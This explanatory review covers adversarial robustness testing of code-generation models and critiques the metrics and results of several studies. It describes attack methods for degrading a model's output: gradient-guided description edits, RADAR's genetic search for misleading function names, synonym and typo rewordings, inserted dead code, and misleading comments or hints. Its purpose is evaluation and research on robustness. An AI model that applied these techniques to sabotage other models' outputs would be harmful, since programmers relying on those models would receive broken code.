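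The result of running a program is also mostly all-or-nothing. A translation with one wrong word may still be useful, whereas one wrong operator made InCoder's program wrong for every list. Some programs fail only on rare inputs, and experimenters can record the share of tests a program passes. Chen and colleagues note that the creators of APPS, a collection of programming problems, reported this share alongside the stricter score because so few programs passed all their tests. But the share depends on which tests someone wrote. For example, the program `return len(data) < 5` would go from passing 3 out of 3 tests to passing 3 out of 13 if someone added ten short lists with repeated numbers to the tests for `test_distinct`.

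## Finding failures and scoring them

Someone attacking a text classifier can use the classifier's confidence score to decide what to try next. The unit tests for a generated program return only pass or fail, so if ten rewordings of a prompt all lead to correct programs, the test results don't show whether any of them nearly caused a mistake.

An open model does reveal the probability of each token in its output. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole program:

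P(program) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

Here m is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. But this figure describes only one program, and a task has many correct ones. Suppose a model answers the `test_distinct` request with Program A 60% of the time and with Program B, which is also correct, 35% of the time. After the request is reworded, it produces Program A 10% of the time and Program B 85% of the time. An attacker who tracks only Program A sees its probability fall from 60% to 10%, although the model still solves the task 95% of the time.

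A program's total probability is even harder to interpret when the program is long. A program of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a total probability of only 0.37. Much of the remaining probability may belong to programs that differ only in a variable name or a comment. A search that lowers the total further may just change those names, while the program's correctness depends on a single operator.

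The attacker could instead estimate the pass rate by generating many programs for each wording. If the true rate is 0.9, an estimate from 20 programs is typically off by about 0.07, so a rewording that lowers the rate to 0.8 may go unnoticed. With 200 programs, the typical error is about 0.02. But TextFooler needed 166 queries on average for a single-sentence film review. With 20 programs per query, a similar search would require generating and running 3,320 programs for one task. At the 18 seconds per program that Paul and colleagues measured, generation alone would take more than 16 hours.

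### Using gradients against GPT-2

Zhu and Zhang's 2023 attack on GPT-2 uses the model's raw output scores to guide changes to the problem description. They had GPT-2 write Python programs for APPS problems at three levels of difficulty (introductory, interview and competition). As Paul and colleagues describe the method, a loss function compares the model's raw scores for each output token with the correct token. The attacker calculates how the loss depends on the description, changes the description accordingly, and runs the model again. These steps repeat until the BLEU score between the new program and the original shows that the output has changed enough. Chen and colleagues, who call the method M-CGA in their 2024 review, add that it finally selects the change with the greatest effect.

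This is close to what HotFlip does with a classifier, except that the loss covers a whole program instead of one label. The gradient provides the missing feedback, because the loss can rise before the program changes. But a task can have many correct programs, so neither a rising loss nor a low BLEU score shows that the new program is wrong.

The attack changed an average of 1.8 words per description. Programs generated from the original and altered descriptions had syntax trees, or diagrams of their grammatical structure, that differed by 34.2% on average. The attack success rate was 65%, but its meaning is unclear. According to Paul and colleagues, Zhu and Zhang counted an adversarial example as a success if the resulting program passed at least one test. Taken literally, this definition would give a less harmful attack a higher success rate. Chen and colleagues give the same 65% without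 this definition and treat it as evidence that the attack works.

The summary may have "passes" where it should have "fails", or the rule may have been meant to exclude programs that don't run. Either way, the figure isn't the share of correct programs that the attack turned into wrong ones. To measure that share, the experimenters would have had to start from programs that passed all their tests, which were rare on APPS even for stronger models than GPT-2. The experiment does show that changing a couple of words can greatly alter the text of GPT-2's programs.

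The method also needs the model's weights, which companies don't release for many of the most widely used code generators. Paul and colleagues add that it could take a great deal of computation on larger models, since every step requires a calculation through the whole network.

### Searching for a bad function name

A search can also work without access to the model's weights. *How Important are Good Method Names in Neural Code Generation?* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents one such attack, RADAR, along with a defence. RADAR searches for a function name that misleads the model, using only the programs the model generates, and leaves the description unchanged. Zhu and Zhang's attack is therefore not the only one on code generation to use the model's responses, though Paul and colleagues do not include RADAR in the earlier work they discuss.

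RADAR first splits the name into its parts, so `decode_dict_to_str` becomes "decode", "dict", "to" and "str". It then collects possible replacements for each part by deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, substituting a lookalike such as "1" for "l", or choosing one of the five words closest in meaning. RADAR measures closeness using word vectors trained on Wikipedia and then on function names, because function names contain abbreviations that are rare in ordinary text.

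Even a short name allows many combinations of changes, and RADAR searches them with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection. It starts with 20 altered names, then runs the model on each and scores it. Names that degrade the model's output more are more likely to contribute parts to the next generation, which also contains a few random changes. The search ends after 50 generations, or earlier if the scores stop improving, so it evaluates at most about 1,000 names per function.

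The score is CodeBLEU, the measure of resemblance to a reference solution that Jha and Reddy used to judge their attack. Yang and colleagues chose it because most datasets have no tests. They did use tests to judge the final result on HumanEval, where the attack success rate has its usual definition:

attack success rate = initially correct tasks that fail after the attack / all initially correct tasks

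They attacked three models with no more than about three billion parameters. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to the following numbers out of HumanEval's 164 tasks:

| Model | Solved before the attack | Solved after it | Initially solved tasks that failed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | 31 | 21 | 14 | 45.2% |
| CodeGen | 35 | 20 | 18 | 51.4% |
| CodeT5+ | 36 | 20 | 18 | 50.0% |

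The total number of solved tasks fell by between 32% and 44%, which is less than the attack success rates. After the attack, Replit failed 14 of the 31 tasks it had originally solved, which leaves 17, but it solved 21 in total, so the altered names must have helped it solve four tasks it had failed before. The same calculation gives three such tasks for CodeGen and two for CodeT5+. Comparing pass rates before and after an attack hides these cases, because the newly solved tasks cancel out some of the new failures.

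As a control, Yang and colleagues replaced the function names at random. Replit then failed 8 of its initially solved tasks, CodeGen 15 and CodeT5+ 13. With the search, they failed 14, 18 and 18, so random renaming alone accounted for more than half of the failures for every model. In TextFooler, by contrast, replacing random words left most of BERT's labels correct. One likely reason for the difference is that a function name has only two or three parts, which gives a search less to choose from. A random name may also contradict the description, in which case the model's failure is easier to excuse.

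Renaming every function to `foo` avoids such contradictions because `foo` is a meaningless placeholder. After the renaming, each model failed nine tasks it had initially solved. The models were evidently relying on the original names for information they should have been able to get from the description.

CodeBLEU was an unreliable guide for the search. On CodeT5+, the older word-substitution method GeneticAttack lowered the average CodeBLEU score from 30.9 to 26.0 and broke 16 tasks. RADAR lowered the score only to 28.5 but broke 18 tasks. A search guided by test results might have found more failures, but it would have lost the gradual feedback of a similarity score.

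On datasets without tests, Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it lowered the CodeBLEU score at all. By that standard, RADAR succeeded in 63% to 75% of cases with three older models, and `foo` in 54% to 56%. These rates aren't comparable with the ones on HumanEval, because harmless changes to a program's text sometimes lower its resemblance to the reference. Even a new name that does no damage would therefore have a sizeable success rate.

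In the HumanEval experiment, Yang and colleagues also removed the sample calls from the prompts, because those contained the original function names. A model given a misleading name therefore had only the description to show what the function should do. This isolates the effect of the name, but models may fail less often on ordinary HumanEval prompts, which include sample calls. The experiment also doesn't measure sensitivity to the wording of the description, which stayed the same.

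### Testing the nearest rewordings first

Paul and colleagues do change the description, and they avoid the problem of the missing score by deciding the order of their attempts in advance. For each task, their algorithm generates a set of rewordings and runs the model on them, from nearest to farthest from the original, until one fails. If none fails, it generates more and continues. It then records the distances of the last success and the first failure. In the experiments, the algorithm replaced up to five words, each with one of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe, which gave an average of 236 rewordings per task.

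The algorithm tries the rewordings nearest to the original first and uses the model's answers only to determine when to stop. It therefore needs no confidence score, and the first failure it finds is the nearest one in the set. TextFooler does not guarantee this, because it keeps whichever substitute lowers the confidence score most and may miss a smaller change elsewhere in the text.

The last success and the first failure are recorded at different distances because rewordings exist only at certain distances from the original description. Suppose a task has rewordings only at distances 1, 2 and 4, and the model succeeds at 1 and 2 but fails at 4. Testing these rewordings cannot show whether the model's limit is closer to 2 or to 4.

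If the model succeeds on a rewording at distance 2 and fails on one at distance 4, adding a rewording at distance 3 shrinks the gap to 3 and 4 if the model succeeds on it, or to 2 and 3 if it fails. Paul and colleagues prove that adding more rewordings can't normally widen the gap. They average each distance over all tasks and report both averages. In their experiments, the averages differed by about 5% overall, which they interpret as an error rate. But the gap shows only how closely spaced the rewordings are. A small gap doesn't make the result more accurate if the failing description asks for a different program.

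The score for a task is also only the distance from the original to the nearest known failure. If the model fails at distance 2, the algorithm never tries the rewording at distance 4, which the model might have handled, so the score doesn't measure how common failures are at greater distances.

Paul and colleagues tested four models on 900 Java tasks, 600 from textbooks and 300 from real projects. On average, the models failed after two to three words were changed. The descriptions averaged about 17 words for the textbook tasks and 25 for the project tasks. The tests took 13 to 17 queries per task on average, depending on the measure of distance.

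The number of words replaced at the first failure depends on which of ten measures the experimenters use to sort the rewordings. Word-level edit distance counts changed words, so the algorithm tries single replacements before double ones, and the first description to cause a failure had an average of between 1.1 and 1.4 replaced words. The other nine measures can place a description with two or three replacements ahead of one with a single replacement, and their averages were mostly between 2.0 and 2.7. The lower figure is the relevant one for a programmer who wants to know the smallest number of replaced words that can cause a failure, which in many tasks was one.

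The choice of measure also affected the ranking of the models. When the language model RoBERTa rated sentence similarity, Gemini Pro 1.0 was significantly more robust than Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon, and Codex was significantly more robust than Falcon. None of the other nine measures significantly distinguished Gemini Pro from all three other models, and two showed no significant differences between any of the models. The average number of queries before the first failure hardly varied between models, from 14.1 for Llama 2 to 15.2 for Gemini Pro, with margins of error of nearly 2.

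Differences between tasks were clearer. Robustness fell as the number of separate paths through the reference solution increased, and it was lower for advanced topics such as multi-threading, where several parts of a program run at once, than for tasks with arrays or strings. These patterns suggest where to test more carefully. Paul and colleagues had chosen the four models for their availability, low cost and wide use when the experiments began, but all four were several generations old by 2026, so the figures can't show how many changed words a current model would tolerate.

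They also can't show how many harmless changes the old models tolerated, because some of the GloVe substitutes change the task. Even replacing a single word with its nearest neighbour can do so. For "with", that neighbour is "and", which turns a request to replace one character with another into a request to replace both. The proof that the algorithm finds the right distances assumes that every rewording belongs to the situation under test. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that one can check this assumption only informally.

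Paul and colleagues' method seems to need fewer queries than BASFuzz, the attack on ordinary text tasks that needs 148 to 286 queries for one adversarial example. BASFuzz combines beam search, which develops several promising series of edits at once, with annealing, which usually accepts worse candidates early in a search and becomes stricter later. It queries the model repeatedly to decide where to search next, while Paul and colleagues query it only to see whether the next rewording on their list fails.

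BASFuzz is faster, however, taking about five to nine minutes per adversarial example. Paul and colleagues' method takes about 350 seconds for each rewording it tests. At an average of 14.5 queries, it needs roughly 85 minutes per task, between 9 and 18 times as long as BASFuzz takes per example. Testing one model on all 900 tasks would take about 53 days on a single computer, though several computers could share the work.

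Most of that time goes into generating test inputs. If a task already had good tests, writing and running 14.5 programs would take about eight minutes, close to the upper figure for BASFuzz. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the work needed to find failures in code generation, because it leaves out checking each answer.

### Three scores for a set of rewordings

Most studies don't search at all. They prepare several rewordings of each task and have to combine the results into a score. Wang and colleagues proposed three scores for ReCode. They create s altered prompts for each task and each type of change, usually five, and count the model as robust on a task only if it solves every one. With one program per prompt, the scores are:

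robust pass = tasks solved on all s altered prompts / all tasks

robust drop = (pass rate on original prompts − robust pass) / pass rate on original prompts

robust relative = (tasks that go from right to wrong + tasks that go from wrong to right) / all tasks

A task goes from right to wrong if the model solves the original prompt but fails on at least one altered prompt. It goes from wrong to right if the model fails on the original but solves at least one altered prompt. Suppose a model produces these results on 100 tasks:

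| Original prompt | Altered prompts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| solved | all solved | 38 |
| solved | at least one failed | 12 |
| failed | some solved, but not all | 6 |
| failed | all failed | 44 |

Robust pass is 38%. The model solved 50 original prompts, so robust drop is (50 − 38)/50, or 24%. Robust relative is (12 + 6)/100, or 18%. The attack success rate is 12/50, which is also 24%.

Robust drop and the attack success rate are equal here only because no task went from failure on the original prompt to success on every altered prompt. If two of the six tasks in the third row had done so, robust pass would be 40% and robust drop only 20%. The attack success rate would still be 24%, since the same 12 tasks broke. New successes can therefore offset new failures in robust drop, as they did in the pass rates in the RADAR experiment.

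Robust relative counts changes in both directions, from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct, on the view that a robust model should give equally good answers to equivalent prompts. Wang and colleagues concede that counting improvements against a model is debatable. A model that never writes a correct program gets a perfect score of 0% on this metric.

Robust drop can also mislead when the models being compared differ in ability. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 original prompts and still solves 40 of them after rewording, while another solves 20 and then 16. The first has a robust drop of 33% and the second 20%, yet a programmer would be better off with the first under either wording. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three scores, so that readers can see both how much performance is lost and how much remains.

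If the model writes several programs for each prompt, robust pass uses a version of the pass@k formula:

1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the tasks

The model writes n programs for each of the s altered prompts. Round i consists of the i-th program for each prompt, and r is the number of rounds in which every program passes.

This grouping makes the score depend partly on luck. Suppose there are two altered prompts and three rounds. For the first prompt, the programs pass, pass and fail. If the second prompt's results come in the same order, both programs pass in two of the rounds, and robust pass for k = 1 is 2/3. If they come in the order pass, fail, pass, both programs pass only in the first round, and the score is 1/3. In both cases, the model passed two times out of three on each prompt. These differences average out over many tasks, but the score for an individual task can be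 misleading.

All the scores also depend on how many altered prompts the experimenters use. When Wang and colleagues raised this number, s, from 1 to 10, the measured losses grew, because every extra prompt is another chance for the model to fail. They recommend five as a compromise, since the computation needed rises in proportion to s. Their overall docstring score requires the model to solve the task on all five versions of each of ten types of change, 50 prompts in total. If each prompt had an independent 2% chance of failure, the model would meet this requirement on only 36% of the tasks. A robust pass score based on 50 prompts therefore can't be compared with one based on five.

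Worst-case scores also don't show how often a model fails. If one model fails exactly one of five altered prompts on every task, while another fails all five on a fifth of the tasks and none on the rest, both solve 80% of the altered prompts. But their robust pass scores are 0% and 80%, respectively. Although an attacker could defeat the first model on any task, ordinary users would get the same number of correct programs from both. The average pass rate on altered prompts would show this similarity, and reporting it takes no extra work.

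### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Robust pass, robust drop and robust relative count every change in the result as an effect of the change in the prompt. This can be badly wrong when the model samples its output at random. Suppose a model solves a task with probability 0.9 however the request is worded, and each run is independent. The chance that it passes on all five altered prompts is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A benchmark made up of such tasks would show a robust pass of about 59%, even though the wording has no effect.

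The other scores are distorted in the same way. The following table gives their expected values for one program per prompt and five altered prompts, when every prompt has the same chance of success:

| Chance of success on every prompt | Robust pass | Robust drop | Robust relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 34% | 47% |
| 0.50 | 3% | 94% | 97% |

A model that is merely inconsistent between runs can look very fragile. The distortion is greatest for tasks the model solves about half the time, which are often the harder ones. Greater variation between runs could therefore partly explain a finding that robustness falls as tasks become more complex.

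The attack success rate can also count chance failures as successful attacks, because it starts from tasks that the model solved once, and some of those successes were lucky. If the true success rate on a task is 0.5 and the experimenter keeps only the cases where the first run passed, about half of them will fail when the model runs again on the same prompt. An experimenter who reworded the prompt between runs would probably attribute those failures to the rewording.

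Chance failures are especially likely to be blamed on the prompt in a search, because a search makes many attempts and keeps the failures. If a model solves a task 90% of the time, there is a 79% chance that it fails at least once in 15 runs. Paul and colleagues' algorithm runs the model once on the original prompt and once on each rewording until one fails. If a model's program differed from the original one in 7% of runs, regardless of the wording, the first failure would come after about 14 attempts on average, which is close to what they measured. If the models were sampling at random, the procedure can't rule out that the failures were due to chance, though this match doesn't prove that they were.

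Wang and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiments by using greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token. Commercial services can still vary slightly from run to run, so repeating a run is a useful check.

Greedy decoding gives repeatable results, but they don't measure how much a rewording changes the odds of getting a correct program. A small change in probability can reverse the result. Suppose a model is about to write the comparison in `test_distinct`, with a probability of 0.51 for `==` and 0.49 for `!=`. A rewording that swaps these two figures changes the greedy program from correct to wrong, while the success rate of a user who samples falls by only two percentage points. But a rewording that lowers the probability of `==` from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the greedy program unchanged, even though it makes failures much more common for that user.

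When a model samples its outputs, experimenters need a control group of repeated runs on the unchanged prompt. For a robust pass based on five rewordings, they would run the original prompt five more times with the same settings and score those runs as if they were rewordings. If the control gives 59% and the real rewordings give 45%, the wording accounts for a loss of 14 percentage points. Without the control, a reader who compared 45% with the ordinary pass rate of 90% would attribute a loss of 45 points to the wording.

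A search also needs a retest, because it selects runs that failed. The experimenters should discard the run that revealed the failure and generate a new set of programs from both the original prompt and the suspicious rewording. If 90 of 100 programs pass for the original and 88 of 100 for the rewording, the search probably found only an unlucky run. If only 20 of 100 pass for the rewording, chance is not a plausible explanation.

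## What tests of large language models found

Wang and colleagues tested nine open models with ReCode in 2022: six versions of CodeGen with 2 to 16 billion parameters, two versions of InCoder, and GPT-J. All are weak by 2026 standards. The strongest, CodeGen-16B-mono, had extra training on Python and solved 50 of the 164 HumanEval tasks on the first attempt. The experiment is still useful because Wang and colleagues published separate results for each kind of change.

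"ReCode: Robustness Evaluation of Code Generation Models" describes its benchmark as having over 30 kinds of change to prompts, but lists 28. Ten alter the docstring, six alter the function's name, six rewrite code already in the prompt, and six alter the layout. Only the docstring changes alter the description of the task.

### Misspellings, synonyms and changes of tense

The following table gives CodeGen-16B-mono's robust drop for each docstring change, meaning the share of its original pass rate it lost when it had to solve every altered version. The examples come from the MBPP task of finding all words in a string with at least four characters. Seven of the changes are random, and Wang and colleagues made five versions of each. The two changes of tense and the translation always give the same result, so each has only one version.

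| Change to the docstring | Example | Versions | Drop on HumanEval | Drop on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future tense | "words which will be at least 4 characters long" | 1 | −2% | 2% |
| Past tense | "words which was at least 4 characters long" | 1 | 0% | 1% |
| Different word endings | "found all word which was" | 5 | 12% | 2% |
| Translation into German and back | "all words in a string at least 4 characters long" | 1 | 20% | 5% |
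| Synonyms added | "find discover all words" | 5 | 26% | 29% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | "at elast 4 chraacters" | 5 | 32% | 25% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | "4 character long in a chain" | 5 | 34% | 43% |
| Wrong letters | "ar leasy 4 characters" | 5 | 38% | 31% |
| Spaces added or removed | "words whichare at least" | 5 | 42% | 29% |
| Random capitals | "fUnctiOn to find All woRds" | 5 | 42% | 35% |

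Misspellings and synonyms hurt performance the most. In one HumanEval task, the model has to return the decimal part of a number, so that 3.5 gives 0.5. Typing errors turned the instruction into "Retuxn the decimal pert of the number" and garbled several words in the explanation above it. The model wrote `int(number) + (number - int(number))`, which returns the original number, instead of `number - int(number)`. The prompt still contained the example with 3.5, which rules this answer out.

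The comparison between rows is not quite fair, because a change with five versions has five chances to cause a failure. If each task affected by random capitals failed on just one of its five versions, the 42% figure would mean that only about 8% of the individual prompts failed. So we can't tell from the table whether one paraphrase does more harm than one set of stray capitals. But the different word endings also came in five versions, and they lowered the model's score far less than misspellings did. The number of attempts therefore can't be the main reason for the large drops.

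Even when the drop is zero, results on individual tasks can change. Wang and colleagues report that putting the docstring into the past tense left CodeGen-16B-mono at 50 solved tasks but changed the result on 7.3% of all tasks, or 12 tasks. The model must therefore have failed six tasks it had solved before and solved six it had failed. It always picked the most probable token, so random sampling didn't cause these changes. More likely, these tasks were near-ties that any small change could tip either way.

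The same calculation shows whether a paraphrase does more than change the results in such cases. On HumanEval, translating the docstrings into German and back caused 14 new failures and 4 new successes. On MBPP, it caused 40 new failures out of 396 tasks and 21 new successes. If a changed result were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, splits this uneven would occur about 3% of the time for HumanEval and 2% for MBPP. The translated docstrings were therefore probably harder for the model, but the effect was modest. Some of the translations may also have changed the task.

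The most damaging changes also tend to be the least realistic. Five annotators rated how natural the prompts were, using 0 for unnatural, 0.5 for possible but rare, and 1 for natural. Unaltered prompts averaged 0.92 on both benchmarks, while altered ones averaged 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to misspellings and random capitals. ReCode capitalises each letter it selects with a probability of 35%, which produces text that few people would type. A single typing error would probably have a much smaller effect than the table suggests.

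### Why larger models gained so little

CodeGen's three sizes allow a fairly clean test of whether larger models are more robust. The table gives the number of HumanEval tasks that the Python versions solved with the original docstring, and the number they solved with every altered docstring as well. (The ten kinds of change give 50 prompts per task, but only 38 of them differ, because three kinds have a single version.)

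| Parameters | Solved with the original docstring | Solved with every altered docstring | Robust drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 38 | 20 | 47% |
| 6 billion | 43 | 17 | 60% |
| 16 billion | 50 | 21 | 58% |

The largest model solved 12 more tasks than the smallest in the original wording, but only one more in every wording. The gain was clearer on MBPP, where the largest model solved 87 more tasks in the original wording and 26 more in every wording.

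Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are better in the worst case but may be overfitting, meaning that they rely on accidental features of their training data. A less worrying possible explanation is that a larger model also solves some harder tasks, but only barely, and a small change is most likely to break those. The robust drop can then rise even if the model handles the easier tasks as reliably as before.

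Wang and colleagues also suggest that CodeGen was more robust than InCoder and GPT-J because its training data were more diverse. At six billion parameters, the Python version of CodeGen solved 17 HumanEval tasks in every wording, compared with 11 for InCoder and 6 for GPT-J. But CodeGen also solved more tasks in their original wording, and it lost a slightly larger share of those successes than InCoder did (60% for CodeGen, 56% for InCoder). The models differed in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the training data.

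### Changes to names and unfinished code

Changing only the style of the function name, for example from `find_char_long` to `findCharLong`, had almost no effect on the number of tasks CodeGen-16B-mono solved. It solved two fewer HumanEval tasks and one more MBPP task. But the MBPP gain came from 35 new successes and 34 new failures, so the style of the name changed the result on 7% of the tasks.

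Wang and colleagues' best-known finding is that models are most sensitive to changes in syntax. In these experiments, the prompt also contained the first half of a correct solution for the model to complete. The partial solution raised the number of HumanEval tasks that CodeGen-16B-mono solved from 50 to 90. After all six kinds of syntax change, the model reliably solved only 26.

Nearly all of this loss came from inserting useless code, which alone reduced the model's score to 26 tasks. None of the other five kinds of change caused a robust drop of more than 15% on HumanEval. Turning for-loops into while-loops, for example, caused a drop of only 2%.

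One of the published failures shows why inserted code is so disruptive. The function converts a number to another base, and the unfinished solution breaks off at the start of a loop. Wang and colleagues' program added two lines there:

```python
ret = ""
while x > 0:
    for _i_3 in range(0):
        return ret
```

The inner loop runs zero times, so the added lines do nothing. But they give the outer loop a body and end with a return statement, so the function looks finished. CodeGen added only an empty line. The resulting program never reduces `x`, so it runs forever for any positive number.

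A programmer would seldom leave a loop like this right where the model has to continue. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the effect of misleading cues at the end of a prompt than of a general weakness with syntax.

Layout changes can mislead a model at the same point. In another HumanEval task, the function squares the list entries at some positions, cubes those at others, leaves the rest unchanged, and adds up the results. An empty line at the end of the unfinished code led CodeGen to leave out the branch for the unchanged entries. For the list [1, 2, 3], its program returned 1 instead of 6.

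### Newer models and other programming languages

*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, by Fazle Rabbi, Zishuo Ding and Jinqiu Yang, extends ReCode's changes to Java, C++ and JavaScript. The earlier work it cites includes two studies from 2023. Zhuo and colleagues found that Codex was vulnerable to carefully crafted changes in the prompt, and Mastropaolo and colleagues found that small changes could affect generated code.

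Rabbi and colleagues retested InCoder and CodeGen, along with two newer models of about seven billion parameters, Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder. They translated the extended HumanEval tests from EvalPlus into the three languages, which gave an average of more than 700 tests per task. They had to correct 30 to 50 reference solutions in each language to make the solutions pass these tests.

They made five altered prompts for each kind of change and scored the models in two ways. One score counts a task as solved only if all five programs pass, as in ReCode. The other requires just three of the five to pass. The results for docstring changes were very different:

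| Model | Language | Solved with the original docstring | Drop if all five must pass | Drop if three must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 6 billion | Java | 15% | 66% | 25% |
| | C++ | 13% | 50% | 16% |
| | JavaScript | 14% | 63% | 33% |
| Magicoder | Java | 63% | 33% | 11% |
| | C++ | 55% | 32% | 11% |
| | JavaScript | 51% | 41% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Java | 55% | 52% | 14% |
| | C++ | 57% | 34% | 7% |
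| | JavaScript | 60% | 42% | 12% |

For the two newer models, most of the drop disappears when three successes are enough. These models usually solved the altered tasks but often failed at least one of the five versions. A programmer who makes an occasional typing error would see results closer to those in the right-hand column.

It is unclear how many of these failures the wording caused. Rabbi and colleagues describe their setup as greedy, but they also report a temperature (a setting that controls randomness) of 0.2 and mention that identical prompts can produce different programs. A model with a 90% chance of success on every prompt would pass all five in 59% of cases and at least three in 99%, so chance alone could produce a large gap between the two scores.

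Rabbi and colleagues chose not to run the same prompt repeatedly, because they wanted to measure the effect of changing the input, not the randomness of the output. Their experiment still produced a partial control, because translating a prompt into another language and back can give the same prompt five times. Any disagreement among the five resulting programs must then be due to chance.

Rabbi and colleagues found changes to names and docstrings at least as harmful as changes to syntax, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' results with ReCode. The difference may come from the scoring. InCoder's smaller version solved about 2% of the Java tasks with the original docstring, or three or four tasks, and Rabbi and colleagues report a robust drop of 88% for it. Losing a whole number of tasks out of three or four can't produce that figure, so it is probably an average over the kinds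 of change. Inserting useless code would then count for only one sixth of the syntax score, whereas in ReCode it could determine the whole score.

Rabbi and colleagues rank Java as the most resilient language and C++ as the most fragile. But five of the six models had a larger drop in Java than in C++ after docstring changes, so the ranking is not a reliable guide to how a reworded request will affect a program in either language. It fits some of their results for unfinished code better, especially those of the older models.

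Their results on model size are as mixed as Wang and colleagues'. When CodeGen grew from two to six billion parameters, the share of solved tasks it lost after docstring changes rose from 56% to 66% in Java, fell from 57% to 50% in C++, and hardly changed in JavaScript. Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder are only slightly larger than the six-billion version of CodeGen, but they solved about four times as many tasks and lost a smaller share of them, so better training evidently helped more than a few billion extra parameters.

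Two annotators compared 300 pairs of original and altered prompts and rated their similarity of meaning at about 0.95 out of 1 on average. But they seldom agreed on which pairs were less similar. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.26 for Java, 0.18 for C++ and 0.06 for JavaScript. The high average suggests that most changes preserved the prompt's meaning, but the ratings are too inconsistent to identify the changes that didn't.

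### Reasoning models

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these reasoning models with models that answer directly. They asked each model for the output of a short program, then altered the program without changing what it does. They renamed variables, rewrote conditions and inserted useless code, or they added misleading comments, misleading print statements or a plausible but wrong hint about the answer.

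The table gives the results for ten of the 16 models. The last column is the average change over all the alterations, relative to the model's original score.

| Model | Reasons before answering | Correct on unaltered programs | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 100.0% | −1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 98.1% | −2.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 98.6% | −4.0% |
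| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 94.7% | −6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | yes | 97.6% | −12.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 85.6% | −6.7% |
| GPT-4o | no | 73.1% | −20.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 72.6% | −28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | no | 63.5% | −30.9% |

The reasoning models were mostly much more robust. The clearest contrast is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which come from the same company. The published scores fit a set of 208 programs. If that is the set's size, no alteration changed GPT-5's total by more than one program.

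Reasoning models were not always more robust, and neither were larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning was about as robust as Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning. Misleading comments lowered the score of Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model, by 27.6%, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B lost only 4.9% on the same test.

These experiments changed program code, and the models had to read a program rather than write one. Reasoning is particularly useful for this because the code determines the answer, so a model that follows it step by step can discover that a comment is wrong. If a request for a new program contains the wrong word, the prompt may include nothing to check it against. GPT-5's result therefore doesn't show that it would handle a badly worded task equally well.

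Gao and colleagues also tried three wordings of the general instructions that accompany each task. The wording made a visible difference on code review and vulnerability detection, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rank varied between 3rd and 18th. But ranks can exaggerate small differences. In code review, all 26 models scored between 26.9% and 31.7%, so a change of one or two percentage points could move a model many places.

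### Chain-of-thought prompts and altered descriptions

*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt asks the model to write down intermediate steps, on altered task descriptions. In one condition, the model had to write pseudocode, an informal outline of the program, before the code. In the other, it had to write the code immediately.

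The researchers used 210 tasks from MHPP, a collection of mostly hard Python problems, and 298 from BigCodeBench, whose descriptions are longer and closer to practical work. They altered only the docstring, with seven kinds of change similar to ReCode's. They generated ten programs from each prompt at two temperatures, which shows chance variation better than generating a single program. Most of the models were small and open, such as DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion.

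Writing pseudocode didn't reliably help even with unaltered descriptions. On MHPP at the lower temperature, it cut CodeLlama-13B's first-attempt score from 17.1% to 8.1%. On BigCodeBench, it raised DeepSeek-Coder's score from 7.4% to 10.4%. Liu and colleagues also found that neither way of prompting was consistently more robust, and that different kinds of change caused different failures. They describe chain-of-thought prompting as fairly resilient to changes in sentence structure but fragile when individual letters change.

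This doesn't contradict the results for reasoning models in *TREAT*, because a small model told to write an outline is very different from a large model that reasons at length before it answers. The tasks also differed, since one experiment altered requests for a program and the other altered finished programs.

Differences in the prompts also limit what the drops mean. When Liu and colleagues altered the docstrings, they warned the model in the prompt about possible noise and told it to infer the intended behaviour. They gave no such warning with unaltered docstrings, so any difference between the two conditions combines the effects of the noise and the warning. The test also differs from ordinary use, where people don't warn a model about their own typing errors.

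The baselines were also low. A score of 7.4% on 298 tasks means only 22 were solved, so one task more or less changes the score by almost 5% in relative terms.

In one example, a small change to the task description altered a model's approach without making its answer any worse. The task was to order jobs that each had a start time and a processing time. If several jobs were waiting, the shortest went first. Given the original description, Qwen2.5-Coder sorted all the jobs by processing time. Given the same description with random changes of capitalisation, it wrote a longer program that simulated the passing of time.

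As printed, neither program solves the task. The program for the original description ignores the start times. Given a job of length 5 that arrives at time 0 and a job of length 1 that arrives at time 1, it puts the short job first, although only the long one is available at the start. The program for the altered description checks the start times but never removes a finished job from the list, so it can choose the same job repeatedly. An experimenter who counted every change of approach as a failure would count this pair against the model, even though both answers are wrong.

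Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty early in its answer predicts failure. They measured uncertainty by how evenly the model spread probability over possible next tokens. When they compared a failed program with a successful one, the failed one had higher early uncertainty only about 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An attacker would therefore gain little from using early uncertainty in place of a classifier's confidence score.

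### Current models and coding agents

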